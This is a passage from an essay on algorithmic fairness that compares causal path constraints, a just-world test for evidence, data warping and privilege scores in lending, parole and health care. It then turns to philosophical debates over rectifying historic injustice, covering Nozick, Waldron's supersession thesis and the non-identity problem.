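Nabi and colleagues expect policymakers, lawyers, ethicists or the public to say which routes are unjust, and they do not defend any particular choice. Later work also leaves the choice to others. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) makes it depend on the field and its ethical standards, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes the approach as letting institutions decide.

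This flexibility lets one method suit both a strength test for labourers and a strength test for accountants. It also lets an institution choose routes that leave its current practice unchanged. In both COMPAS experiments, the researchers treated prior convictions as fair. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, some of those convictions result from the extra patrols, and the "fair" model preserves the patrols' effect.

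A lender could use the method to pursue a redress target by blocking only the causal path that runs through the past policy. But the lender would need data on how the policy affected each family, which the COMPAS and income datasets don't contain. The causal paths also start from race or sex, so the objection that nobody can change a person's race applies here too.

Nabi and Shpitser suggest that a university could reverse the method for affirmative action. It would set a minimum for the effect of race along chosen causal paths, so that belonging to a disadvantaged group raised an applicant's chance of admission. They don't say how high the minimum should be. If the aim were redress, setting it would require an estimate of the harm.

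### Effects that the data cannot reveal

Statisticians say an effect is not identified when no amount of the available kind of data can show how large it is. Suppose police watch some streets closely, but nobody records which ones. People who live there will have more prior convictions and more new arrests. An analyst who compares defendants with the same number of convictions can't separate the effect of race from the effect of the street. The COMPAS experiments assume that no such hidden factor exists, which is hard to believe when an arrest is the usual evidence of reoffending.

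Nabi and Shpitser offer three remedies:

- Measure the hidden factor, or find a good substitute for it.
- Constrain a larger set of routes whose combined effect the data can reveal. This limits the unjust effect only if all the routes push in the same direction. If race lowers someone's chance of a job by 10 points along one route and raises it by 10 along another, the total is already zero and the constraint changes nothing.
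- Calculate the largest and smallest values the effect could have, though nobody has worked out such bounds for every case.

They reject a fourth option, used by earlier researchers, of deleting arrows from the graph until the effect can be calculated, because the result would then depend on assumptions that the analyst does not believe. For decisions such as parole, they write that "failure today and a better method tomorrow is preferable to an improper correction". A court that must rule on a defendant now may find this advice hard to follow, but it can at least avoid calling its current tool fair.

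Even when a discriminatory effect can be identified from the data, correcting for it can fail if the outcome model is wrong. Nabi and Shpitser simulated 4,000 records with a direct effect of about 3. They then fitted a model with the wrong formula for the outcome and constrained its estimate of the effect to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. By the model's estimate, the discrimination had almost disappeared, but a more robust estimate put the effect at 3.07, as large as before.

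### Whether evidence would survive without the injustice

Loi and colleagues start by comparing two ways of deciding where to send police patrols, and do not try to build a fair distribution. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across a city, to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more mistaken stops. Loi and colleagues think the first is still less fair, and would remain so even if the police adjusted the two systems to make equally many mistakes.

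They explain the difference with a test in four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the injustice and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

They suggest that redlining and segregation led to underfunded schools and scarce jobs, which in turn led to poverty and crime. Without redlining and segregation, they argue, crime would be spread more evenly, and past crime in a neighbourhood would be a much weaker predictor of future crime there. Historical crime data therefore fail the test, whereas camera footage passes because a camera would record an attacker in a just society too.

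Whether historical crime data are acceptable depends on what caused the pattern they record. Records of theft at a busy railway station are acceptable, since crowds would attract pickpockets even without past discrimination. A burst of burglaries on one street over several nights is also acceptable as evidence that another may follow.

The test assumes that the evidence is informative to begin with, but police sometimes use evidence that isn't. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America*, the predictive policing tool Geolitica had a success rate below 1 per cent in Plainfield, New Jersey. A police force would have reason to drop such a tool regardless of how informative its predictions would be in a just society.

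Loi and colleagues believe that COMPAS would largely fail the test, because it relies on facts such as arrests and employment, whose link to reoffending may depend on disadvantage. A tool that used only the seriousness of the current offence, credible threats or a stated plan to flee could pass. Prior convictions are harder to judge. They fail if people reoffend because they return to the same unjust conditions, but they would keep some predictive value if some people would be prone to violence in any society.

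### Three patients and a scarce drug

The healthcare cases show the difference between an unjust cause of a condition and an unjust reason why the condition matters. In each, an algorithm predicts that a scarce drug will help a patient less than it would help others.

| Why the drug may help less | Result of the test | What Loi and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic variant changes how the body processes it | Passes | The hospital may take the variant into account |
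| The patient has type 2 diabetes, partly because of unequal access to good food and preventive care | Passes | The hospital may take the diabetes into account, and policymakers should address its causes |
| Low income or unstable housing makes it hard to attend appointments or store the drug | Fails | The hospital should offer the drug along with practical help |

The patient with diabetes may have suffered as much injustice as the patient without stable housing, but diabetes would weaken the drug's effect even in a just society, and transport to the clinic would not change that. Poor housing interferes with treatment only because nobody has provided a place to store the drug or a way to get to appointments.

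This case also shows how much the test differs from redress. A redress target would be based on the treatment the patient would have received if injustice had not caused her diabetes. She might then have first claim on the drug, even though it would help her less than it would help the other patient. Loi and colleagues let the drug go to the other patient and leave the injustice to be corrected elsewhere.

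### Punishment and support

Failing the test is a reason for caution about responses that impose a burden, such as more police searches, jail or refusal of treatment, and an additional reason to offer support. If a neighbourhood's crime figures are informative only because of segregation and poverty, responding with more searches burdens residents for what was done to them. The city could instead use the same figures to reduce the harm, by providing street lighting, neighbourhood mediation or money for local services.

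The argument works best when the support acts on the unjust mechanism. For example, providing transport to appointments removes the reason low income predicted a poor result, so the prediction stops being true. Evidence that passes the test also does not favour punishment over support, since a blood alcohol reading can justify suspending a driver's licence or offering treatment.

COMPAS could be used both to restrict people and to help them. Severson describes a New Mexico jail whose staff use the tool within 72 hours of a person's arrival to help choose a security level. Staff could instead use its needs scales to direct the same person to drug treatment or job training. On Loi and colleagues' view, an unjust history would be a reason to hesitate over the stricter security level and to offer the training.

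However, "caution" leaves a judge with much to decide. A defendant may be dangerous even if injustice explains why, and the test does not settle how much risk the public should accept from him. The boundary between punishment and support can also be unclear. A caseworker's visit may help a family or begin the process of taking a child away. Loi and colleagues make a similar point about police officers, whom residents may see as helpful neighbours or as an outside force.

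### Hellman's objection to compounding injustice

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offers an older account of why accurate evidence can be unfair. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she argues that a decision-maker compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to act in a way that makes the victim worse off. Her example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Amy is more likely than other women to be killed in the coming year, so an insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more for life insurance, adding a financial loss to the harm of the abuse.

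Hellman treats this as a moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. An insurer that charged abused women the normal price might lose customers to its competitors, so she suggests that a law binding all insurers may be the answer. An employer might prefer a slightly less qualified applicant whose school the state had unjustly underfunded, but need not hire someone who can't do the job.

The two accounts differ over that applicant, whom Hellman calls Aliyah. Her lack of skills would predict poor work in a just society too, so it passes Loi and colleagues' test. Hellman still thinks the employer has a reason to discount it, because it results from an injustice. She would say the same of the patient with diabetes. Her account therefore comes closer to redress, though under it the employer need only avoid making things worse. Nobody has to work out what Aliyah would have achieved at a better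 school.

Loi and colleagues object that Hellman's account can't explain why cameras seem fairer than predictive policing, since both add to the burdens of neighbourhoods that have already suffered injustice. They may overlook that Hellman's definition depends on the decision-maker's reasons. Officers who follow up camera footage act because someone has committed a crime, and they need not treat the neighbourhood's disadvantage as a reason to act. Loi and colleagues could answer that the crime is itself an effect of injustice. It is unclear whether that effect is immediate enough to count, because Hellman gives no exact limit.

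*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson 2021) criticises the account from the opposite direction. Eidelson imagines a parole board that uses a personality test to predict violence. Child abuse has made one prisoner more prone to violence, but the trait would predict violence even in a world without child abuse. Eidelson sees no special wrong in using the result, because the board cares about the trait regardless of where it came from. This reasoning is close to the test that Loi and colleagues proposed four years later. Hellman replied that her intuitions and Eidelson's may simply differ on such cases.

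Eidelson's own reason for departing from accurate predictions is that when disadvantage follows race, it feeds stereotypes, isolates whole communities and reduces the next generation's chances. He thinks society should break up this pattern, and that the case for doing so would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. If he is right, history matters much less than a redress target implies, and a parity target may be better. Like Wachter and colleagues, he warns against loans that many of the new borrowers could not repay.

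### How much anyone can know about a just world

A critic may doubt whether anyone can say what would happen without segregation and discrimination, since they have affected so much of American life. Loi and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty but ask only for reasonable confidence. Witnesses would still see and report suspects in a just society, because redlining does not affect their eyesight or memory. A postcode would probably no longer predict loan repayment, because it does so now largely by reflecting who had access to wealth.

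The reply is convincing for those two easy cases but weaker for prior convictions, where Loi and colleagues can say only that the link to future crime "could well disappear". The reply also leaves open which injustice to remove. If only the federal redlining maps were removed, postcodes would probably still predict repayment. Removing all housing segregation would change far more, but the resulting world would be less "nearby" and claims about it less certain.

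A pass-or-fail test hides this uncertainty. Hellman handles it better, because she treats the reason against a decision as stronger when injustice is more likely to have caused the correlation. Loi and colleagues could likewise ask a judge to be more cautious when more of a score's predictive value seems to depend on injustice.

Even so, their test requires much less knowledge than a redress target does. A judge could be fairly sure that a defendant's address would do little to predict reoffending in a city without segregation, without knowing what COMPAS score that defendant would have received there.

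## Credit decisions made on data adjusted to a world without the disadvantage

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) propose estimating the score a person would receive in a just world, which Loi and colleagues' test does not require. They would train, test and use a model entirely on data adjusted to approximate that world. A bank following their proposal would adjust an applicant's savings and loan amount, as well as the repayment records of the past customers used to train its model.

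### Three questions that come before the model

Their starting point is Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. No two people are alike in every respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter for the task. For income tax it is earnings, and people who earn more usually pay a higher rate. Bothmann and colleagues call the relevant quality a person's "worthiness", and they want people outside machine learning to answer three questions about it:

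1. Which attributes, if any, are protected?
2. What makes someone worthy for this decision? For a loan, it might be the chance of repaying.
3. How should treatment depend on worthiness? A bank might set a cut-off, or lower its interest rate as the chance of repaying rises.

If no attribute is protected, worthiness is the person's real chance of repaying, π. If a protected attribute affects that chance, worthiness is instead ψ, the chance the person would have in the "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, where the attribute affects the outcome neither directly nor through other facts such as savings. ψ replaces π because a society may choose to bear the consequences of racial profiling, for example, rather than leave them with the individual.

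On this view, a wrong prediction is itself unfair because it treats a person as more or less worthy than they are. Bothmann and colleagues therefore argue that fairness and accuracy do not conflict, provided the developer measures accuracy in a world without the disadvantage. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* tests that claim experimentally.

They remove every effect of the attribute, arguing that many laws forbid treating people differently because of sex or ethnicity, whether the effect is direct or indirect. This argument is weak because a law can forbid a lender to treat women worse for being women without requiring it to ignore a difference in savings.

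The FiND world resembles the imagined case in counterfactual fairness, but Kusner and colleagues imagine a female applicant as male in a society that works as ours does. In the FiND world she is still a woman, and being a woman makes no difference to the outcome. A counterfactually fair model usually learns from actual outcomes, whereas a FiND model learns from adjusted ones. If examiners marked Black students down, for instance, a FiND model would be trained to predict the marks they would have received without the prejudice.

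### A woman's rank among women and among men

Nobody has records from the FiND world, so a developer has to approximate them by changing real ones, which Bothmann and colleagues call warping. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) give a method in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*. They illustrate it with German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan records, and assume this causal graph:

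```
gender, age ---> credit amount ---> good or bad risk
gender, age ---> small savings ---> good or bad risk
gender, age ----------------------> good or bad risk
```

The method gives each woman the value of a man of her age who has the same rank among men as she has among women. For a woman of age c with a credit amount of x, her rank is

p = P(amount ≤ x | woman, age c),

and her adjusted amount x̃ is the value for which

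P(amount ≤ x̃ | man, age c) = p.

Suppose her credit amount is 2,250, and women of her age average 2,000 with a standard deviation of 500. She is half a standard deviation above the average, which on a bell curve puts her at about the 69th percentile. If men of her age average 3,000 with a standard deviation of 800, a man at the same percentile has 3,000 + 0.5 × 800 = 3,400, which becomes her adjusted amount.

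A real dataset may contain only a handful of women of exactly her age, so the researchers estimate the ranks in five steps:

1. Fit one model that predicts women's credit amounts from their age, and another for men.
2. Subtract the predicted amount from each person's actual amount. For her, the residual is 2,250 − 2,000 = 250.
3. Find the rank of her residual among those of all the women, here the 69th percentile.
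4. Find the men's residual at the same rank, here 400.
5. Add it to the amount that the men's model predicts for someone of her age: 3,000 + 400 = 3,400.

The third step takes a shortcut by comparing her with women of every age, which works only if the spread of amounts is similar at every age. If older women's amounts vary more, the method will treat a slightly unusual older woman as an exceptional one.

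The developer adjusts savings in the same way, and adjusts the outcome last because it depends on the amount and savings. For example, a woman defaulted although the women's model predicted a 55 per cent chance that she would repay, so her residual is 0 − 0.55 = −0.55. If the men's residual at the same rank is −0.35, and the men's model predicts a 90 per cent chance of repayment for someone with her adjusted amount and savings, her adjusted outcome is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. This is above a cut-off of one half, so the developer changes her default in the bank's files to a repayment in the training data.

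When a new applicant is a woman, the bank adjusts her credit amount and savings with the models it has already fitted. It can't adjust her outcome, which is still unknown. The bank then applies a prediction model that it trained on the adjusted records and that does not use gender. Men's records stay as they are, but the predictions for men can change because the model was trained on adjusted data about women.

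### fairadapt and the problem of yes-or-no facts

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) had already matched ranks in this way in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, which introduced the software package fairadapt. The package estimates the ranks with quantile regression forests, large sets of decision trees that predict a whole distribution rather than just its average. It does not need the shortcut about equal variation, and it lets the analyst exempt a variable if the attribute's effect on it seems fair, much as Nabi and Shpitser leave some routes open. If the analyst exempts nothing, the predictions satisfy demographic parity even when the assumption about ranks is false.

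Plečko and Meinshausen also show why the outcomes need adjusting as well as the applicants' facts. Suppose a lender adjusts income but exempts a second fact that differs between the groups and has no effect on repayment. The original repayment records still contain the effect of group membership, so a model trained on them will use the exempt fact as a stand-in for the group and restore part of the gap.

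Facts with only two possible values cause a different difficulty, because people who share a value cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose half the men have adequate savings but only 40 per cent of the women do. To bring the women up to half, fairadapt has to change the record of one in six of the women without adequate savings (0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1). The data give no basis for choosing which ones, so the software picks them at random. Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024), in *fairadapt*, point out that this randomness would remain even with unlimited data. An applicant who is refused a loan because of the draw may take little comfort from its being done for fairness. Giving all the women without adequate savings a value of one-sixth would avoid the draw, but then a lender with a cut-off would have to accept all of them or none.

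Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker avoid the random draw by keeping fractional values, so a woman can have a "small savings" value of 0.24, although real records have only 0 or 1.

Plečko and colleagues call a woman's adjusted record her "fair twin", the record she would have had as a man. Bothmann and colleagues also see a philosophical difference between this method and their own. They want to avoid imagining a change of gender, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, among others, have criticised, so they describe their method as changing only her credit amount, savings and outcome. This describes the aim better, but the calculation is nearly the same, since both methods give her the figures of a man with her rank.

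*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) distinguishes the effect that being a woman has under present social norms from the effect it would have if the norms that define the category were different. The FiND world concerns the second effect, and here the new description leaves a problem unsolved. Warping estimates that effect using figures for men under present norms, but men's savings might also be different in a society where gender had never affected savings.

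### Simulated borrowers, German loans and Florida defendants

Bothmann and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 simulated sets of borrowers, for which they could generate the FiND world as well as the real one. They repeated the test with data in which gender affected age, but gave the two methods a graph that left out this effect.

| | No adjustment | Warping by residuals | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
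| Gap in predictions between men and women, correct graph | 11.2 points | −0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Gap with the faulty graph | 17.2 points | 3.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Correlation with individual ranks in the FiND world, correct graph | – | 0.89 | 0.81 |

With the correct graph, both methods removed the gap on average, though fairadapt's results varied about twice as much across simulations. With the faulty graph, the residual method left about a fifth of the gap and fairadapt left about a third.

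The comparison favours the residual method because its models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data. A lender would not know that form. The researchers also built the simulated FiND world by giving women values from the men's distributions. The test therefore shows that warping can reach this target from imperfect data, but not that a world without the disadvantage would look like the target.

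On the German Credit records, a model trained in the ordinary way predicted correctly for 71 per cent of both men and women. After warping, the figures were 70 per cent for men and 75 per cent for women. Bothmann and colleagues describe this as better performance for the disadvantaged group, but they caution against ranking the two models, since each predicts outcomes in a different world. The answers used to score the second model also come from the warping, and the test set had only 200 people, about 60 of them women, so a rise of four points amounts to two or three women.

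Warping raised the predicted chance of being a good risk for every woman in the test set, and young women gained most. For a 22-year-old with small savings who wanted a credit of 1,567, the chance rose from 58 to 79 per cent. Her adjusted record showed a credit of 2,095 and savings that were no longer small. Across the dataset, savings changed far more than credit amounts did, so most of the measured disadvantage operated through savings.

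*What Is Fairness?* applies the same method to the Florida records on reoffending, with white defendants as the standard. Predictions for non-white defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average. They fell for 76 per cent of these defendants and rose for 24 per cent.

The largest changes are hard to accept as estimates for individuals. Warping reduced one 63-year-old man's prior offences from 23 to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83 to 30 per cent. Under the original model, eight fewer offences would have lowered it only to about 60 per cent. The rest of the drop came from retraining, which cut the weight on each prior offence by two-thirds. The smaller weight also affected white defendants, whose records were unadjusted. The predicted chance for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 prior offences fell from 94 to 53 per cent. The weight may have fallen because prior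 offences would predict reoffending less well in a fairer world, or as a side effect of altering the outcomes, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

### Privilege scores

If a developer can predict for the same person in both worlds, the difference between the predictions is an estimate of how much the attribute helps or harms them. Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) call it a privilege score in *Privilege Scores*:

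privilege score = real-world prediction − fair-world prediction.

Their invented example is Amina, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its model gives her a 30 per cent chance of repaying. In a world without gender discrimination her chance would be 97 per cent, so her score is 0.30 − 0.97 = −0.67. The paper then divides the score by source:

| Source | Contribution to Amina's score |
|---|---|
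| No degree in science or engineering | −0.25 |
| No leadership job | −0.12 |
| Everything else | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.67 |

To get the first two figures, the analyst replaces each fact with its adjusted value and records how the real-world prediction changes. The size of each change can depend on which fact is replaced first, so the analyst averages over every possible order, a technique from game theory called Shapley values. The last figure is the effect of switching to the model trained on fair-world data.

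The bank might defend the first two contributions by arguing that career path is a legitimate guide to credit risk. Amina could reply that the remaining −0.30 is evidence of direct discrimination, though it also includes the effect of any indirect route that the bank's data omit.

Her score has a 95 per cent interval from −0.90 to −0.55. An analyst calculates such an interval by redrawing the data at random many times and repeating the whole calculation. The interval allows for chance in the data but not for a mistaken causal graph, so a court could easily take the score to be more certain than it is.

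The researchers applied the scores to 2022 US mortgage records from the same public source that So and colleagues used. In Louisiana, 71 per cent of applications from white people succeeded, compared with 47 per cent from everyone else. With the other recorded facts held equal, white applicants' privilege scores were 0.22 higher in Louisiana, 0.10 higher in Wisconsin and 0.04 higher in New York County (Manhattan).

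The average score for non-white applicants in Louisiana was −0.25. Loan amount, debt and the purpose of the loan accounted for only 0.07 of this. The paper concludes that racial discrimination in the state works either directly or through factors missing from the data. But credit history is one of the missing factors, as it was in So and colleagues' study, so the remaining 0.18 may include discrimination by lenders, the effects of older discrimination on people's credit records, and differences with other causes.

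Some of the individual results are plainly wrong. One Louisiana applicant for an $85,000 loan went from an 18 per cent chance of approval to 100 per cent, although lenders there approved only 71 per cent of white applicants. In New York County, warping turned a loan of $15,000 into one of minus $84,770. Adding a residual to a prediction can produce such figures, and the prediction model must then extrapolate to loans unlike any in its data. A few such errors can have little effect on averages over thousands of people, but they matter much more if an institution acts on one person's score, as in the paper's invented case of Bell, whom a law school admits because her score of −0.2 is below its threshold.

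The paper also reports results for what it calls "college admissions", although the data record whether 22,407 law students later passed the bar exam. The pass rate was 78 per cent for Black students and 96 per cent for the others. Black students' average privilege score was −0.15, and 0.11 of that came through their scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Bothmann and colleagues infer that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. That follows only if a higher LSAT score makes someone more likely to pass the bar. If both exams reflect earlier schooling, coaching for the LSAT would raise scores without changing the pass rate.

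### The graph, hidden causes and preserved ranks

All these results depend on an assumed causal graph. Bothmann and colleagues chose their graphs to illustrate the method, not from evidence about German borrowers or Florida defendants, and they want subject experts to help draw the graph in any real use. *Privilege Scores* repeats the test of a graph with an arrow missing. Individual totals were still about right on average, but their division into sources was less accurate. For the part of the score that applies to the whole population, the 90 per cent interval contained the true value in only 31 per cent of cases.

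Warping also requires that the data include every important common cause of the variables it adjusts. Suppose that people with wealthy parents tend to save more and are also more likely to repay, because their parents help in an emergency. If the bank has no record of parents' wealth, its model will overestimate how much savings affect repayment. Raising a woman's savings in the data then makes her look more likely to repay than she would be if she really had those savings. The 2024 version of fairadapt can allow for some hidden common causes, but most of the experiments assume there are none.

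The assumption about ranks is the hardest to check, and Plečko and Meinshausen concede that it cannot be tested even in principle. They defend it partly by arguing that matching ranks changes the data as little as possible. They also doubt that it could be fair for a very successful person to lose her rank.

These reasons support choosing the assumption as a convention, but they give little reason to believe it, since discrimination rarely harms everyone in a group in proportion. Like the simple methods that Rosenblatt and Witter favour, warping would leave Ann behind Beth in the earlier law school example, even if only Ann's school had suffered. The papers nevertheless say that warping can identify the individuals who suffered most discrimination. But it finds the people whose predictions change most under the model. Two women with the same age, credit amount, savings and outcome get the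 same adjustment, even if a bank once cheated only one of them.

### Which group sets the standard

The examples so far adjusted women's data to men's and non-white people's data to white people's. Bothmann and colleagues accept that adjusting in the opposite direction, or to something in between, would remove the effect of the attribute equally well, and they call the choices "equally valid". But the choice changes the results for the people concerned. If men's data is adjusted to women's in the worked example, the woman with a credit amount of 2,250 keeps it, and a man with 3,400 moves down to 2,250.

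In the lender's example, using group A as the standard would give B the same wealth as A at every rank, and the lender would approve 60 people in each group, compared with 30 in each if B were the standard. Plečko and Meinshausen likewise note that a parole model adjusted to white defendants predicts fewer new offences than one adjusted to Black defendants. In the 2024 paper's university admissions example, women are the standard, and one male applicant's score falls from 1.95 to 0.43 on a scale where most scores lie between −2 and 2.

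Bothmann and colleagues recommend adjusting the smaller group to the larger, because the larger group supplies more data for the estimates. This is statistically sound, but it makes a moral choice depend on group size. In a country where the disadvantaged group is the majority, following the advice would mean adjusting the advantaged minority down to the majority's level.

Using the better-off group as the standard assumes that its records already look as they would in a fair world. That assumption is wrong if the group gained from a past policy, as the lender's group A may have. As a compromise, Plečko and Meinshausen suggest adjusting the data in both directions, training a model on each version and averaging the predictions. The average treats the groups evenly, but there is no reason to think that the fair level lies halfway.

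### Removing one policy instead of every effect

Under a redress target, the lender would approve 45 people in group B. Warping B to A's level raises this to 60, because it removes every effect of group membership, whatever its source. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* offers a possible defence of warping when it describes protected attributes as summaries of the historical processes that fairness researchers want to address. If all the effects of race come from past wrongs, removing every effect redresses all those wrongs together. That premise is more plausible for race in American housing than for, say, age, which affects income in any society.

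Even then, the adjustment does not show what each institution did or how much of the gap it caused. A bank that warps its data corrects for the effects of schools, employers and the federal government as well as its own.

Plečko and Meinshausen sketch a narrower version, in which an analyst who knew how much policing each defendant had experienced could adjust prior convictions for that alone and leave any other difference between the groups unchanged.

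A lender could do the same with redlining. It would rank the families in B that the policy reached by wealth, and treat each as having the wealth of the family at the same rank among those in B that the policy did not reach. The second group would be the obvious standard if its families were otherwise similar and the policy had not affected them indirectly. But mortgage records do not show which families the policy reached.

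## Stolen land and the dispute over what would have happened

Better archives might one day show which families redlining affected, but philosophers who write about slavery and the seizure of indigenous land have asked whether even complete records would be enough. A redress target assumes that justice can require people to bring about what would have existed without a wrong, and these philosophers disagree about whether it can.

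### Nozick's principle of rectification

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick holds that people are entitled to what they own if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it by gift, sale or another voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. Whether a distribution is just therefore depends on how it came about. If one person has ten units and another has five, swapping their holdings leaves the pattern unchanged but may rob the first person. A redress target also depends on history, whereas a parity target depends only on how outcomes are distributed between groups.

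Some holdings come from theft, fraud or slavery rather than just transfers, so Nozick adds a principle of rectification. It combines what people know about past injustices and their consequences with a "best estimate" of what would have happened without them, and produces one or more descriptions of who should own what. If actual holdings match none of these descriptions, society has to change the holdings to match one.

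When it is uncertain what would have happened without an injustice, Nozick would allow the use of an expected value. Suppose a government seized a family's farm in 1900. Without the seizure, there is a 50 per cent chance that the family would still own the farm, now worth $400,000, a 30 per cent chance that they would have sold it and have $100,000 left, and a 20 per cent chance that they would have nothing. The expected value is $230,000, though the family would not have that sum in any of the three cases. The figure works better as an average over many families than as a claim about what this family would have had.

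Nozick left most of the details open, including how far back to go and what descendants owe each other. He also did not say whether to compare the present with a world without the wrong or with one in which the wrongdoer promptly compensated the victim. But he suggested that a society that knows little of its history might instead follow a rough rule about how goods should be distributed. If the worst-off people are the most likely to descend from victims, it could try to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He conceded that this particular rule might be implausible.

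The suggestion gives a reason to use parity targets that does not depend on valuing equality. A lender that cannot trace any family's loss might equalise approval rates because that is the closest it can get to redress. In the earlier example, it would make 15 more loans than redress required.

### Choices that nobody made

Jeremy Waldron's article "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992) is the standard challenge to this way of thinking. As Harrison (2021) explains in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Waldron wrote mainly about the land that European settlers wrongfully took from Maori in New Zealand. To work out who would own that land now if it had not been taken, someone has to say what the Maori owners would have done with it. They might have kept it, sold it a generation later or lost it in a bet.

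One difficulty is that nobody knows what would have happened if the land had not been stolen. According to Truccone in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, colonisation and the slave trade were "inseparable components" of industrialisation, so a history without them would differ from ours almost everywhere. Loi and colleagues reply that some counterfactuals can be known well enough, but this is little help with a century of land sales.

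Waldron's deeper objection would remain even if the predictions were perfect. Føllesdal's *Indigenous Minorities and the Shadow of Injustice Past* quotes him as writing that it is "the act of choosing that has authority". If your neighbour correctly predicts that you would sell your car for $5,000, he still may not take the car and leave the money, because you haven't agreed to sell it. Likewise, a correct prediction that a tribe would have sold its land in 1880 does not show that the tribe has lost its claim. Nozick makes a similar point when he says that a thief gains no right to his loot just because his victims could have given it to him, yet Nozick's own principle of rectification relies on choices that nobody made.

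This objection is strongest when what would have happened depends on people's decisions, but it is weak against the main part of the kidney correction, where hospitals only had to redo a calculation.

Waldron considers assuming that the owners would have chosen rationally and so ended up at least as well off as they began. But he points out that a man who actually lost his land in a reckless bet could ask why indigenous owners should be protected from bad luck that he has to bear. Føllesdal uses hypothetical choice more narrowly, arguing that asking what everyone could agree to helps test whether a society's rules are fair but does not bind particular people as their actual consent would. On that view, imagining what owners would have sold can't settle who owns a particular field.

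Seizures of land also changed prices and ownership throughout the economy, so almost everyone's property depends on them to some degree. Waldron asks why, if so much is open to revision, people should recreate the world that would have existed instead of trying to build a better one.

### Claims that shrink with each generation

In "Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights" (1981), George Sher argues that claims to compensation based on what would have happened weaken as later choices intervene. Suppose a law school unjustly rejects a student who would have become a rich lawyer. The school owes him only the part of a rich lawyer's lifetime income that would have followed from admission itself, because he would have earned most of that income through years of work that he has not done.

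The part of descendants' wealth that would have come from the stolen property becomes small over several generations. If each generation gets half of what it owns from its parents and half from its own work and decisions, only a sixteenth, about 6 per cent, of what the original owner's great-great-grandchildren would have had traces back to that property. The figure of one half is invented, but the same shrinking happens with any inherited share below one.

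Sher makes an exception for entitlements that would have lasted without anyone doing more to earn them. Føllesdal thinks this exception may cover a people's control over its territory, if nobody should be able to sell territory. Savings and house values, which matter more to a lender, depend heavily on later decisions.

### The waterhole and the stolen car

A simpler argument for returning land avoids these problems. If the land is still being kept from its rightful owners, the injustice is continuing, and we can see how to end it without imagining another history. The first of Waldron's two answers is that ownership matters largely because people build their lives around what they own. After several generations, the original owners' descendants may no longer build their lives around the land, while the people now living on it do.

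The second is the supersession thesis, which holds that changed circumstances can make a situation just even though it arose unjustly. Waldron imagines two groups on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, group Q forces its way into group P's waterhole and refuses to share its own. A drought then dries up every waterhole except P's. Members of Q would die without that water, so justice now requires P to share it, and Q's use of it is no longer unjust. Waldron thinks growing populations and changing needs may have made settlers' holdings just in a similar way.

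The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* replies that P need not become a joint owner, since the groups could divide the waterhole so that neither depends on the other. Even if Q may now drink, it still owes P for the years in which it took water without any right to it. Harrison argues that changed circumstances can end a claim to restitution (giving back the thing itself) without ending a claim to reparation (making good the damage).

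Waldron's own example of a stolen car shows the difference between returning property and compensating for its theft. Years after the theft, the thief's daughter treasures the car and knows nothing of its history, and the original owner has lost interest in it. It may be wrong to take the car from her, but the thief could still owe the owner money. Waldron has since accepted that supersession applies to returning property and does not cancel compensation for the original wrong. He also now describes supersession as a matter of degree.

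Critics object that the thesis rewards people who hold on to stolen land until circumstances change. Waldron answers that a principle can be true even if some people would exploit it. The lesson for a redress target is that a past policy can leave someone with a claim to payment even where it would be wrong to take a home or loan from its present holder.

### People who would not otherwise exist

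Sher (2005) notes in *Transgenerational Compensation* that many people think compensating someone means making him as well off as he would have been without the wrong. This view faces the non-identity problem, which *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution* illustrates with Robert, a present-day descendant of slaves. Who is born depends on which egg meets which sperm, so anything that changes which couples meet, or when they conceive, changes who exists. Had slavery never happened, Robert's ancestors would almost certainly not have met, and he would not have been born. There is then no level of well-being he would have had without slavery to which compensation could restore him.

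The problem affects any target world that removes a wrong committed before the applicant was conceived, though it does not make slavery any less wrong. Someone born in 1985 probably would not exist in a world without redlining, because her grandparents would have lived on different streets and met different people. The problem does not arise for the kidney patients, because they were already alive when the formula inflated their results.

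A lender could still estimate that 45 of every 100 people in group B would have passed in the target world, even if the same people would not have existed there. But the lender could not use that estimate to pick out 15 applicants and tell them they would have passed. Treating the group as the victim helps only in part, because someone still has to explain why the group's claim should benefit these particular members.

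A student in a Pomona College philosophy course raised a case where the comparison also gives an odd result. If some people would have died in a war had slavers not captured them, then slavery left them better off than they would otherwise have been, and on this measure they are owed nothing. The teacher replied that the enslaved people's wages were still stolen, and that saving someone's life doesn't give anyone the right to enslave them.

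### Harm renewed after a child's conception

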